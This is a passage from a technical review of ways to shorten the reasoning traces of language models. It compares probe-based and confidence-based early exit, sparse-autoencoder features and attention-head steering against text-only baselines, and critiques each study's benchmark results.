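2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each chunk and mark it right or wrong against the answer key. Merge chunks that have no answer into a neighboring chunk.
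3. Record the last layer's activation at the final token of each chunk.
4. Train a small network to predict the mark from the activation.

The trained probe then scores the answers in order, and the trace ends at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. The table applies this, with invented probe scores, to the invented trace from earlier, which counts the whole numbers up to 50 divisible by 3 or 5.

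| Chunk | Answer | Words so far | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | 26 | 26 | 0.35 |
| Steps 3–4 | 23 | 41 | 0.88 |
| Steps 5–6 | 23 | 62 | 0.94 |
| Steps 7–8 | 23 | 77 | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.85 ends the trace after 41 of its 77 words, and one of 0.9 ends it after 62. If the probe had scored the first answer at 0.95, the model would have stopped with the wrong answer.

On MATH problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.6% with full traces. A probe threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. At the same trace length, stopping with the probe scored 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of chunks. A probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH, but it did little better than guessing on logic puzzles.

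These savings come from cutting finished traces. Zhang and colleagues took the intermediate answer as final and counted tokens only up to the cut, whereas a live system would also have to find the intermediate answers and write a conclusion. They compared the probe only with the fixed stopping point, so the 24% does not measure how much it would save over a text-based rule. *LYNX* (2025) describes a live version, which reads the activation whenever the model writes a cue word. It gets its training labels by forcing the model to stop at each cue and sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out problems to keep the error rate below a chosen level.

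### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, the confidence-based method introduced earlier, needs no trained classifier. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, have the software watch for words such as "Wait". It replaces each one with a prompt for the final answer and calculates the model's confidence in the result:

- C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and each p is the highest probability at that token. If the confidence C is above 0.95, the model stops thinking. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 has a confidence of about 0.94, so the model keeps thinking. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, the confidence is about 0.985, so the model stops.

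The table gives averages over five benchmarks. Dynasor-CoT, which reads only text, stops here when three trial answers in a row agree.

| Model | Full thinking | Dynasor-CoT | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 68.2%, 16% of tokens saved | 69.2%, 39% saved |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 83.6%, 14% saved | 83.7%, 43% saved |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.1%, 7% saved | 84.0%, 19% saved |

The gain of five points for the 7-billion-parameter model is probably misleading. With full thinking, it scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Tan and colleagues measured 47.5% for the same model. Many traces probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so stopping early would raise the score just by letting the model answer. Waiting for three matching answers is a cautious rule, and a looser one might have narrowed the gap between Dynasor-CoT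 and DEER.

Confidence is a poor stopping signal if it rises too early. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), this happens with Qwen3 models, so DEER also requires them to write the end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer. On MATH500, stopping on the marker alone gave higher accuracy than stopping on confidence alone. The marker is part of the text, so checking for it doesn't require output probabilities.

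Other methods track how the signal changes over time. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) models how confidence changes over the trace. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a lasting change in entropy, because a rule that reacts to a single low value can stop the reasoning during a brief dip.

*Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) extends DEER with an internal signal, the entropy of the attention heads, which measures how widely they spread their attention over earlier tokens. After the first possible stopping point, the model may stop only if its confidence is high and this entropy has not risen too much. The entropy condition can delay a stop but can't make it earlier, so the method can't save more tokens than DEER at the same confidence threshold. It could save more at equal accuracy only if the entropy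 condition made it safe to lower that threshold.

### Avoiding the cost of trial answers

Trial answers take time to generate. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai et al., 2025) avoids them by building on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It adds three outputs to the draft model, which estimate confidence, progress through the reasoning and the number of tokens still needed. To make the training labels, it inserts the closing marker after each paragraph of a finished trace and finds the earliest point that gives the same final answer. In use, it checks the three estimates at the end of each paragraph and stops the thinking if they pass their thresholds.

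In the table, each cell gives accuracy, tokens and running time relative to full thinking.

| Model and benchmark | Full thinking | Speculative decoding alone | DEER | SpecExit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 95.3%, 1,414, 1.00 | 94.8%, 1,408, 0.90 | 94.3%, 960, 1.48 | 93.8%, 649, 0.49 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH500 | 96.6%, 6,719, 1.00 | 96.6%, 6,670, 0.75 | 94.4%, 4,893, 0.98 | 96.8%, 4,777, 0.69 |
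| Distilled Llama 8B, GSM8K | 76.4%, 1,008, 1.00 | 79.3%, 976, 0.44 | 74.7%, 710, 0.77 | 75.3%, 333, 0.18 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, MATH500 | 81.8%, 6,878, 1.00 | 80.8%, 6,172, 0.69 | 80.8%, 3,533, 1.14 | 80.6%, 1,968, 0.41 |

The paper's headline saving of 66% comes from the third row, measured against speculative decoding alone. Accuracy in that comparison falls from 79.3% to 75.3%, although the abstract describes the saving as achieved without compromising accuracy. The fourth row is more convincing because SpecExit uses 1,565 fewer tokens than DEER at nearly the same accuracy, a large saving for a probe over a confidence rule.

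This still doesn't show that activations contain information that the text lacks. SpecExit learned from examples of when to stop, while DEER applies an untrained rule with a single threshold. A text classifier trained on the same labels might have done as well.

A probe's clearer advantage is speed, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. DEER took longer than full thinking in two of the four rows, despite writing far fewer tokens, because producing trial answers took time. Yang, Si and colleagues propose generating the trial answer in parallel with the trace, which would reduce the delay.

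### Text, probabilities and activations compared

Tan and colleagues tested all three kinds of signal on the same models, but they allowed each method only one decision, made before the thinking began. The next table extends their results for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model to four benchmarks. ProbeConf is the probe by Zhang and colleagues, and Entropy stops when the entropy of a trial answer is low. Each cell gives accuracy and token count.

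| Method | Reads | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | – | 92.3%, 1,687 | 93.0%, 4,100 | 40.0%, 15,024 | 47.5%, 8,447 |
| Dynasor-CoT | Text | 92.1%, 1,330 | 89.2%, 2,993 | 40.0%, 13,587 | 31.3%, 4,778 |
| DEER | Probabilities | 92.6%, 1,476 | 93.2%, 3,912 | 40.0%, 14,603 | 47.0%, 8,269 |
| Entropy | Probabilities | 92.2%, 1,505 | 92.6%, 3,871 | 40.0%, 12,784 | 48.0%, 6,693 |
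| ProbeConf | Activations | 91.6%, 1,394 | 92.2%, 3,950 | 46.7%, 11,025 | 47.0%, 8,190 |

No kind of signal is best on every benchmark. The text rule beats the probe on both measures on GSM8K, and the entropy rule beats the probe on both on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. The probe does best on AIME 2025, but scores there move in steps of 6.7 points, so its lead in accuracy is apparently a single problem out of 15.

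Tan and colleagues conclude that internal states are more reliable than language for deciding when to stop. But two of the methods they count as internal, DEER and Entropy, use only output probabilities. They also picked the best-performing thresholds for the three internal methods, while Dynasor-CoT had a fixed setting.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Their probe combines the activations of all tokens so far to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. They also forced the model to answer at each point and recorded the probability of each option, and they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace and report whether the model had settled on an answer.

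On MMLU's fairly easy questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before Gemini could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three improved at similar rates. Much of the trace on easy questions thus seems unnecessary, but forced answers can show this without a trained probe. Gemini's delay is also weak evidence of how much a text-based rule could save, because Gemini was told to abstain until the trace indicated an answer and not to work one out itself.

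Stopping R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and also kept 97%. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The main results don't include the savings from stopping on forced answers, so they don't show whether the probe saves more than that method would. In the smaller distilled models, the probe outperformed forced answers later in the trace, so it may be more useful for those models.

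### Testing activations against the text

A more direct test is to train one classifier on activations and another on the text of the same traces. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this using only the first step of each trace from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both classifiers predicted whether the trace would end in the right answer.

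Yuan and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong trace in which the correct trace scores higher. If three correct traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The probe reached 0.787 and the text classifier 0.590. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the model's internal states reflect errors that aren't apparent from its text. But the text classifier weights words by how rare they are (TF-IDF) and can't follow an argument, so it treats "3 × 5 = 15" and "3 × 5 = 16" as almost the same. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses a stronger baseline with eleven features of the trace, including how often the model checks or backtracks and where the final answer appears.

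The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the probe on complete traces, 0.953 on 200 problems in one table and 0.800 on 89 problems in another. The claim that the first step achieves 98% of full-trace performance uses the lower figure. With the higher figure, it would be 83%. The Qwen model is also not a reasoning model, and the first-step AUROC for a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was only 0.686.

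Even if a first-step signal is reliable, a high score means only that the trace will probably end well. Most of the necessary work may still remain, so the score would not indicate when to stop. The signal would be more useful for abandoning traces that are likely to fail.

### Detecting errors without correcting them

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe to improve the answers, in four ways:

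- **Steering:** Removing the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four points. The strength that achieved this in a 7-billion-parameter model cost the 3-billion-parameter model six points.
- **Selection:** The probe picked the most promising of 12 traces. This gave 62% accuracy in the smaller model, compared with 75% for a majority vote and 88% for a perfect choice.
- **Self-correction:** Making the model retry every problem lowered accuracy by three points. Retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by one.
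- **Patching:** Replacing activations in a wrong trace with those from a correct one cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. An equal blend of the two cut it to zero.

They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but can't be used to change it. One result suggests otherwise, since subtracting the error direction in the patching test raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages suggest that this was two extra problems out of 15.

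Early exit requires less of a probe than improving the reasoning does, because the probe only has to indicate whether to keep an answer the model has already produced. It doesn't have to influence how the model reasons. A probe that underestimates the answer's chance of being correct wastes some tokens, while one that overestimates it can stop the model before it corrects a mistake. The failure in selection is more worrying for early exit, because selection also only requires the probe to judge answers, and a majority vote that uses only the answers did better.

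### Question difficulty

A probe can also score well by recognizing hard questions. The earlier invented table on reflection had 100 traces on easy questions, 90% of them correct, and 100 on hard questions, 30% correct. If ties count as half, a classifier given only whether each question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875), or 0.81. That is higher than the first-step probe's 0.787, although the classifier uses no information from the trace.

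Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this problem. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison for five models. In the four ordinary models, wrong traces had higher error scores on average, though one difference was slight. In the distilled reasoning model, right traces had higher scores on average, but the difference was not significant, and only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces.

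Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, examined difficulty more thoroughly. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. This restriction matters because in an earlier test, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion in the part the probe read.

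On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the written tokens. Kirin then ran the test on 1,164 new questions and added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of proof steps it needs.

| What the classifier reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
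| Activations | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.734 |

The activations improve on the baseline with question facts by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, however, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. So the activations carry some information about the particular attempt. The signal was strongest where the wrong response would later commit to an answer sooner than the right one, which suggests that the signal partly reflects haste. On GSM8K, the same test gave 53%, which is consistent with chance.

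The within-question signal was also present in the text. A word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, about as often as the probe.

Results for text depend heavily on which model reads it. On the first set of questions, the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.641, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model built for classification, reached 0.770. DeBERTa matched the probe, but its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled responses by their first final answer instead of their last. A comparison using only the Qwen model would have shown the activation probe ahead by 0.206.

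*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found little gain from using activations to predict whether an answer was right. They were only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline, which included the question's category as a measure of difficulty. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. Activations may therefore carry more information about what a model will do than about whether it is right.

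### Which steps matter

The strongest published case for activations concerns individual steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. They take a trace up to the point where it suffices for the answer, then remove steps one by one as long as at least four of five sampled completions stay correct and the model would still plausibly write the remaining text. When they used gradients inside the network to choose which steps to try removing first, only 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and benchmark.

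A probe trained on these labels identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, reached at most 60%. Word-based classifiers, sentence embeddings and a fine-tuned text model (ModernBERT) all did worse than the probe, and so did a regression on surface features such as position, length and amount of arithmetic. The probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when its model was given the step without the preceding reasoning.

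The comparison with Gemini is unfair because Gemini received instructions but no training examples. Its ranking of steps for removal was also worse than a random order, so it may reflect a different definition of importance. The labels come from a method that uses the network's own gradients, which could favor a probe of the same network, although Nikankin and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test with other labels.

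They also had one model read traces that another had written, and trained a probe on the reader's activations. This probe worked as well as one trained on the writer's activations. That undermines their conclusion that access to the text is not enough, because the reader received only the text. The information must therefore be in the text, even if it takes a large network to extract it. An outsider could do the same with a visible trace from a closed model, much as Wang and colleagues used a small local model to compute entropy for Claude's traces.

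The probe has no direct use in early exit, because it reads a step's activations after the model has already generated the step's tokens. It could help select shorter traces for training, which Nikankin and colleagues suggest but did not try.

### The next answer or the final one

A probe that seems to read the model's final answer may instead be reading the answer the model is about to mention. Just before a model writes "B", its activations must contain whatever produces "B", even if the model rejects that option two lines later. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes at the same positions, one for the next candidate the model names and one for its final answer.

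The experiments used a synthetic task in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model weighs several candidates. Two probes read the model's activation just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, while the other identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Replacing this activation with one from just before a different candidate changed the next candidate to match in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%.

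The opposite happened with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and position, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The warning applies most to probes that predict which answer a model will give, and less to the probe by Zhang and colleagues, which evaluates an answer the model has already written.

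A probe can predict a model's final answer without showing whether that answer is correct. On the 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. Using such a probe to stop early on these questions would save tokens mainly by reaching the same mistakes sooner. The saving is still real if more thinking would not have corrected them.

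### Controls for a claim of internal advantage

To show that activations improve early exit, a study would need four controls:

1. **A strong reader of the text.** It should have the same training labels and see the same preceding text as the probe. A separate language model reading the trace counts as a text method, even if the classifier uses that model's activations.
2. **A baseline for difficulty and confidence.** It should include facts about the question and the output probabilities, and the probe should also separate right and wrong answers to the same question.
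3. **A second target.** Where the probe predicts an answer, another probe at the same positions should predict the next candidate to be named.
4. **A live comparison at equal accuracy.** The rivals should include trial answers that agree and trial answers with high confidence, with thresholds chosen on other problems. The cost should cover trial answers, the final conclusion and any extra model.

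Kirin's study applies the first two controls and finds that the text holds about as much information as the activations, but it doesn't measure token savings. SpecExit has the best live results, but its comparison doesn't include a trained text reader or a rule based on agreeing answers. A probe could fail the first control and still be worth using, because reading an activation takes much less compute than running a second model over the trace.

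## Sparse features, attention heads and circuits

A steering direction built from averages represents reflection as a single thing. Finer methods split an activation into thousands of features, pick out individual attention heads, or trace which features lead the model to write a particular word. A few of these methods have shortened traces by up to 46% in working models and by more than half in a close copy of one. However, the methods with the largest reductions find their targets with lists of hesitation words, and their developers have not always compared them with simply suppressing those words.

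### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer row of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by the matching feature and adds up the results. Training penalizes the autoencoder for reproducing the activation inaccurately and for using many features at once. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that turns the 4,096 numbers of an activation into 65,536, of which at most 50 are non-zero at any position.

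Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could represent the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The penalty pushes it toward 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which uses one direction instead of two.

The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats it as a set of linear probes without known labels. To find "reasoning features", researchers usually run a model on reasoning text and on other text, then look for features that are more active on the reasoning text.

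Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what this procedure finds. They sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general web texts, in pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's average on reasoning text and its average on web text, divided by the typical spread of the values. The 100 highest-ranked features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and texts.

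These features clearly separate the two kinds of text. But words like "Wait", "But" and "Let" are also more common in reasoning traces, so a feature that only detects such words would rank just as high.

### Why sparsity may favor a cue

Ma and colleagues argue that the penalty on using many directions makes word detectors more likely. They model an activation during reasoning as:

- h = a·v + b·g

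Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents the content of the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace and is spread at random over k − 1 other directions, and b is its typical size. They assume that the autoencoder already has the right directions, at right angles to each other. Its coefficients for these directions then minimize the squared error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. This shrinks each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if its absolute value is below λ/2.

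Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the content is spread over 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Each direction of the content has a typical size of only 0.1, so only about 5% of them exceed the cut-off of 0.2. Measured by the sum of squares, about 1% of the content survives, compared with 64% of the cue. The theorem gives an upper limit on the share that survives:

- share ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / 2b

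In the example, u is 2 and the limit is 5.4%. With 400 directions instead of 100, u is 4 and the limit falls below 0.01%.

The argument assumes that the content has no recurring direction of its own. A trained autoencoder learns its directions from data, so it could learn one for any form of reasoning that recurs often enough. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof about trained autoencoders.

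### Injected words and paraphrases

For each of the 100 candidates, the main experiment inserts three of the tokens that activate that candidate most into web text that contains no reasoning. Other versions insert short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. If the candidate becomes much more active, the words alone are enough to trigger it.

The test covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts. The share of candidates that responded ranged from 45% to 90%. The table shows four combinations, including both extremes. A large effect means a d of at least 0.8, and a smaller one means a d between 0.2 and 0.8.

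| Model | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Smaller effect | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 34 | 41 |

The upper figure of 90% is somewhat high, because Ma and colleagues classed each feature by its strongest response to any of the insertions and counted even small effects. The test also shows only that the inserted words are sufficient to activate a feature. A feature that responds to an inserted "wait" might also respond to reflection without that word.

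They examined this possibility in 248 candidates that showed no clear effect, taking up to 20 from each combination. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample. Ordinary texts that fit the proposed pattern counted if they activated the feature at more than half its maximum. Paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the feature most counted if activation fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

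This standard is strict because a genuine reasoning feature has to respond reliably to reasoning, stay inactive on text that merely sounds like it, and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. A feature that detected most reflections in most wordings could still fail after ten rounds of deliberate attempts to find counterexamples. The result also concerns only single features, and Ma and colleagues note that information about reasoning may be spread over many features or mixed with word cues in the same one. Most of the models they tested are ordinary instruction-following or base models. They chose features by contrasting reasoning with web text, whereas shortening a trace requires features that distinguish reflection from progress within the same trace.

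Ma and colleagues' small steering study provides little evidence about efficiency because it measured accuracy but not length. They amplified three features in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. For the three features, accuracy went from 26.7% to 26.7%, 20.0% and 10.0% on AIME, and from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6% on GPQA-Diamond. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but "minimal" is hard to accept. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steering probably damaged the model's output. They did not try weakening a feature, which is what a method for shortening traces would do.

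Nagilla, Manta and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared good reasoning with bad (*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, 2026). They trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses. Some of its features separated the two groups, but a word-based text classifier did too, with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out responses. Many of the differences were in form. For example, 99% of the high-reward responses put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

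A feature that only detects a word can still be useful for efficiency. Turning down a feature that promotes "wait" may shorten a trace, as penalizing the word does. The findings of Ma and colleagues imply that researchers would need to compare this saving with the saving from suppressing the word before attributing it to a representation of reasoning.

### Features that control hesitation

Fang and colleagues made that comparison for a different purpose. They wanted a model to use a chosen strategy, such as backtracking or planning, more often. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that converts activations into logits, and kept the features that most strongly raise the scores of words associated with the strategy. This removed over 99% of the features. They then tested the remaining features on 50 partial solutions and kept the best feature.

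On AIME problems, language models judged that steering with the chosen feature made the strategy more evident in 76% of cases, averaged over five strategies and two models. The figure was 62% with an averaged direction and 41% when the scores of the strategy's keywords were raised directly. For backtracking in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 69% with the feature, 67% with the averaged direction and 30% with the keywords.

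So a feature can control a strategy much better than a short list of words can. But Fang and colleagues took their features from the model's last layer, and a vector added after that layer acts almost like a fixed change to every word's score, as the earlier comparison of steering and penalties explained. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a longer, better-weighted list of words, which someone could read off the feature and apply as a logit change. Fang and colleagues used the method to correct errors, which raised accuracy by 7 points, and did not try to shorten traces.

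Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the hesitation that reasoning models express with "wait". They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to compare the distilled Llama model with its base model. They estimated the effect of each of 32,768 features on the probability of "wait", and kept the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. Steering with single features made the model start over, recall unrelated facts or wrap up its answer.

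They then amplified four of these features, one at a time, on 100 MATH500 problems. All four lengthened the answers, by a median of 21% to 45%, although three of them came from the group that makes "wait" less likely. One explanation is that a feature can replace "wait" with another way of going back, such as returning to the original problem. Knowing how a feature affects the likelihood of "wait" is evidently not enough to predict how amplifying it will change the length of the trace.

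### Steering chosen attention heads

Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, used these heads in a method called CREST. They labeled steps by keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and trained a separate probe on each head to tell steps with a keyword from steps without one. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, some probes were right more than 85% of the time. Weakening the heads with the most accurate probes reduced the number of reflective steps, while weakening those with the least accurate probes had almost no effect.

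For each selected head, CREST computes a vector v from the head's average activation over the steps with a keyword. After every step, it removes the part of the head's current activation that lies along v, then stretches the remainder to the activation's original length. If v is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) and then (0, 5). With this method, there is no steering strength to tune. But because v is an average rather than a difference between two kinds of step, it also contains whatever the head does at the end of every step.

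The comparison includes two text-only methods: a penalty on words such as "Wait" and the early-exit method Dynasor. The table gives accuracy and token counts for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2022–24 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 91.6%, 4,020 | 44.4%, 13,709 | 43.3%, 12,139 | 87.5%, 5,912 |
| Word penalty | 92.4%, 3,173 | 44.4%, 11,112 | 33.3%, 11,225 | 90.0%, 5,532 |
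| Dynasor | 92.0%, 3,619 | 45.1%, 10,314 | 41.0%, 9,360 | 75.0%, 7,809 |
| SEAL | 91.2%, 3,335 | 42.2%, 12,448 | 36.7%, 11,692 | 87.5%, 4,784 |
| CREST | 92.4%, 2,661 | 44.4%, 9,488 | 43.3%, 8,083 | 92.5%, 3,937 |

On MATH500, CREST matches the word penalty's accuracy with 512 fewer tokens (13% of the full length), which is a marginal saving in the sense defined at the start. On AIME 2022–24, CREST uses 826 fewer tokens than Dynasor, the better text-only method, but is slightly less accurate. CREST is also more accurate than SEAL and uses fewer tokens in every column. These results are some of the best published evidence that finer internal analysis saves more tokens than either word suppression or a single averaged direction.

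The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are less clear. On MATH500, Dynasor scored 89.0% with 3,267 tokens, while CREST scored 84.8% with 4,106. The largest reported token saving, 37.6% on AMC 2023, came with a rise in accuracy from 72.5% to 90.0%, but that benchmark has only 40 problems. On AIME 2025, CREST's accuracy for the same model is 30.0% with 11,101 tokens in one table and 20.3% with 12,393 in another.

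The method is also less selective about heads than its description suggests. Zhang, Wu and colleagues got the best results by steering about 38% of all heads, and they chose that share using AIME 2022–24, which is also one of the test sets. Savings were smaller in newer models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model saved 8.6% on competition problems and nothing on programming. The researchers give no text-only baseline for the newer models.

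### Editing the weights of a few heads

*ThinkEdit* deals with traces that are too short. In three distilled models, responses with very little reasoning were less accurate than average, even though short responses should come from easy questions. The paper computes a length direction from long and short traces, then measures how strongly each attention head pushes the activations towards the short end. About 2% of the heads, mostly in the middle layers, push especially strongly.

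The method changes those heads permanently. If v is the direction of short reasoning, scaled to length 1, and W is the matrix that writes a head's output into the activation, the edit is:

- W ← W(I − vvᵀ)

This removes the component of the head's output along v and leaves the rest unchanged. It alters 0.1% of the model's parameters and adds no overhead when the model runs.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.2% to 83.3% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 82.3% to 89.0% in the 8-billion one and from 90.8% to 93.5% in the 14-billion one. Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems changed by less than a point in all three. The shortest 5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K responses grew from 73 tokens to 93. Average length over all responses rose by about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest, so the models became more accurate while using roughly the same number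 of tokens.

The labels came from the trace's token count, and the main results compare the edited models only with the originals. A developer who noticed the same pattern in the text could make the model continue whenever it stops too early, for example by adding "Wait". The researchers suggest that this technique may fit poorly with the model's natural reasoning, but their results don't show whether editing the model works better. They also steered all three models towards shorter traces along the same length direction, and accuracy fell on GSM8K and hard MATH problems, so finding that direction did not show which reasoning the models could do without.

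### Editing a written explanation

Vitenko's VERS, described earlier, also ends with one fixed direction, which it gets by editing a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of activations. It uses the text of the trace to choose where to edit, picking points just before paragraphs that open with one of 13 doubt markers, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The edit replaces only the last paragraph of each description, which predicts what the model will write next, and always uses the same replacement text.

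At one of the 35 points, the model has calculated an area of 624, although the problem gives it as 288. The description correctly mentions a contradiction and predicts that the model will ask what went wrong, but it also quotes a sentence that isn't in the trace. The edited version predicts a sentence starting with "Therefore".

Vitenko checked that single edits have the effects their wording implies. When continuing from just before a "Wait" paragraph, the model expressed doubt 96.5% of the time. An edit lowered this to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector of the same length. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit whose wording implied doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

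The finished direction saves more tokens than one built from averages, but it often reduces accuracy. On MATH500, VERS cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's tokens by 31.3% and its accuracy by 3.05 points. The averaged direction saved about two thirds as many tokens and lost about half as much accuracy. Of all the methods here, VERS was compared with the widest set of text-only baselines, including two word bans and a prompt asking for brevity. As described earlier, its small lead over the better-placed ban did not hold on competition problems.

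In another test on 387 questions, Vitenko let the model think until four trial answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer at once lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with normal thinking. Continuing with VERS instead cut the remaining thinking by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7). The model thus seems to need some thinking after its answer settles, but much less than it normally does. The test did not include a word ban from the same point, as in CALM.

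It is unclear how much the descriptions contribute. The autoencoder recovers 63% of the variation in activations on web and chat text, but only 30% on reasoning traces. Directions from different traces and points had cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.999, while directions from different wordings of the fixed replacement text averaged only 0.75. This suggests that the direction depends more on the replacement text than on what the autoencoder extracts from any particular trace. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten texts about checking and continuing, with no description of an activation, would produce a similar direction.

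### Explaining overthinking and reducing it

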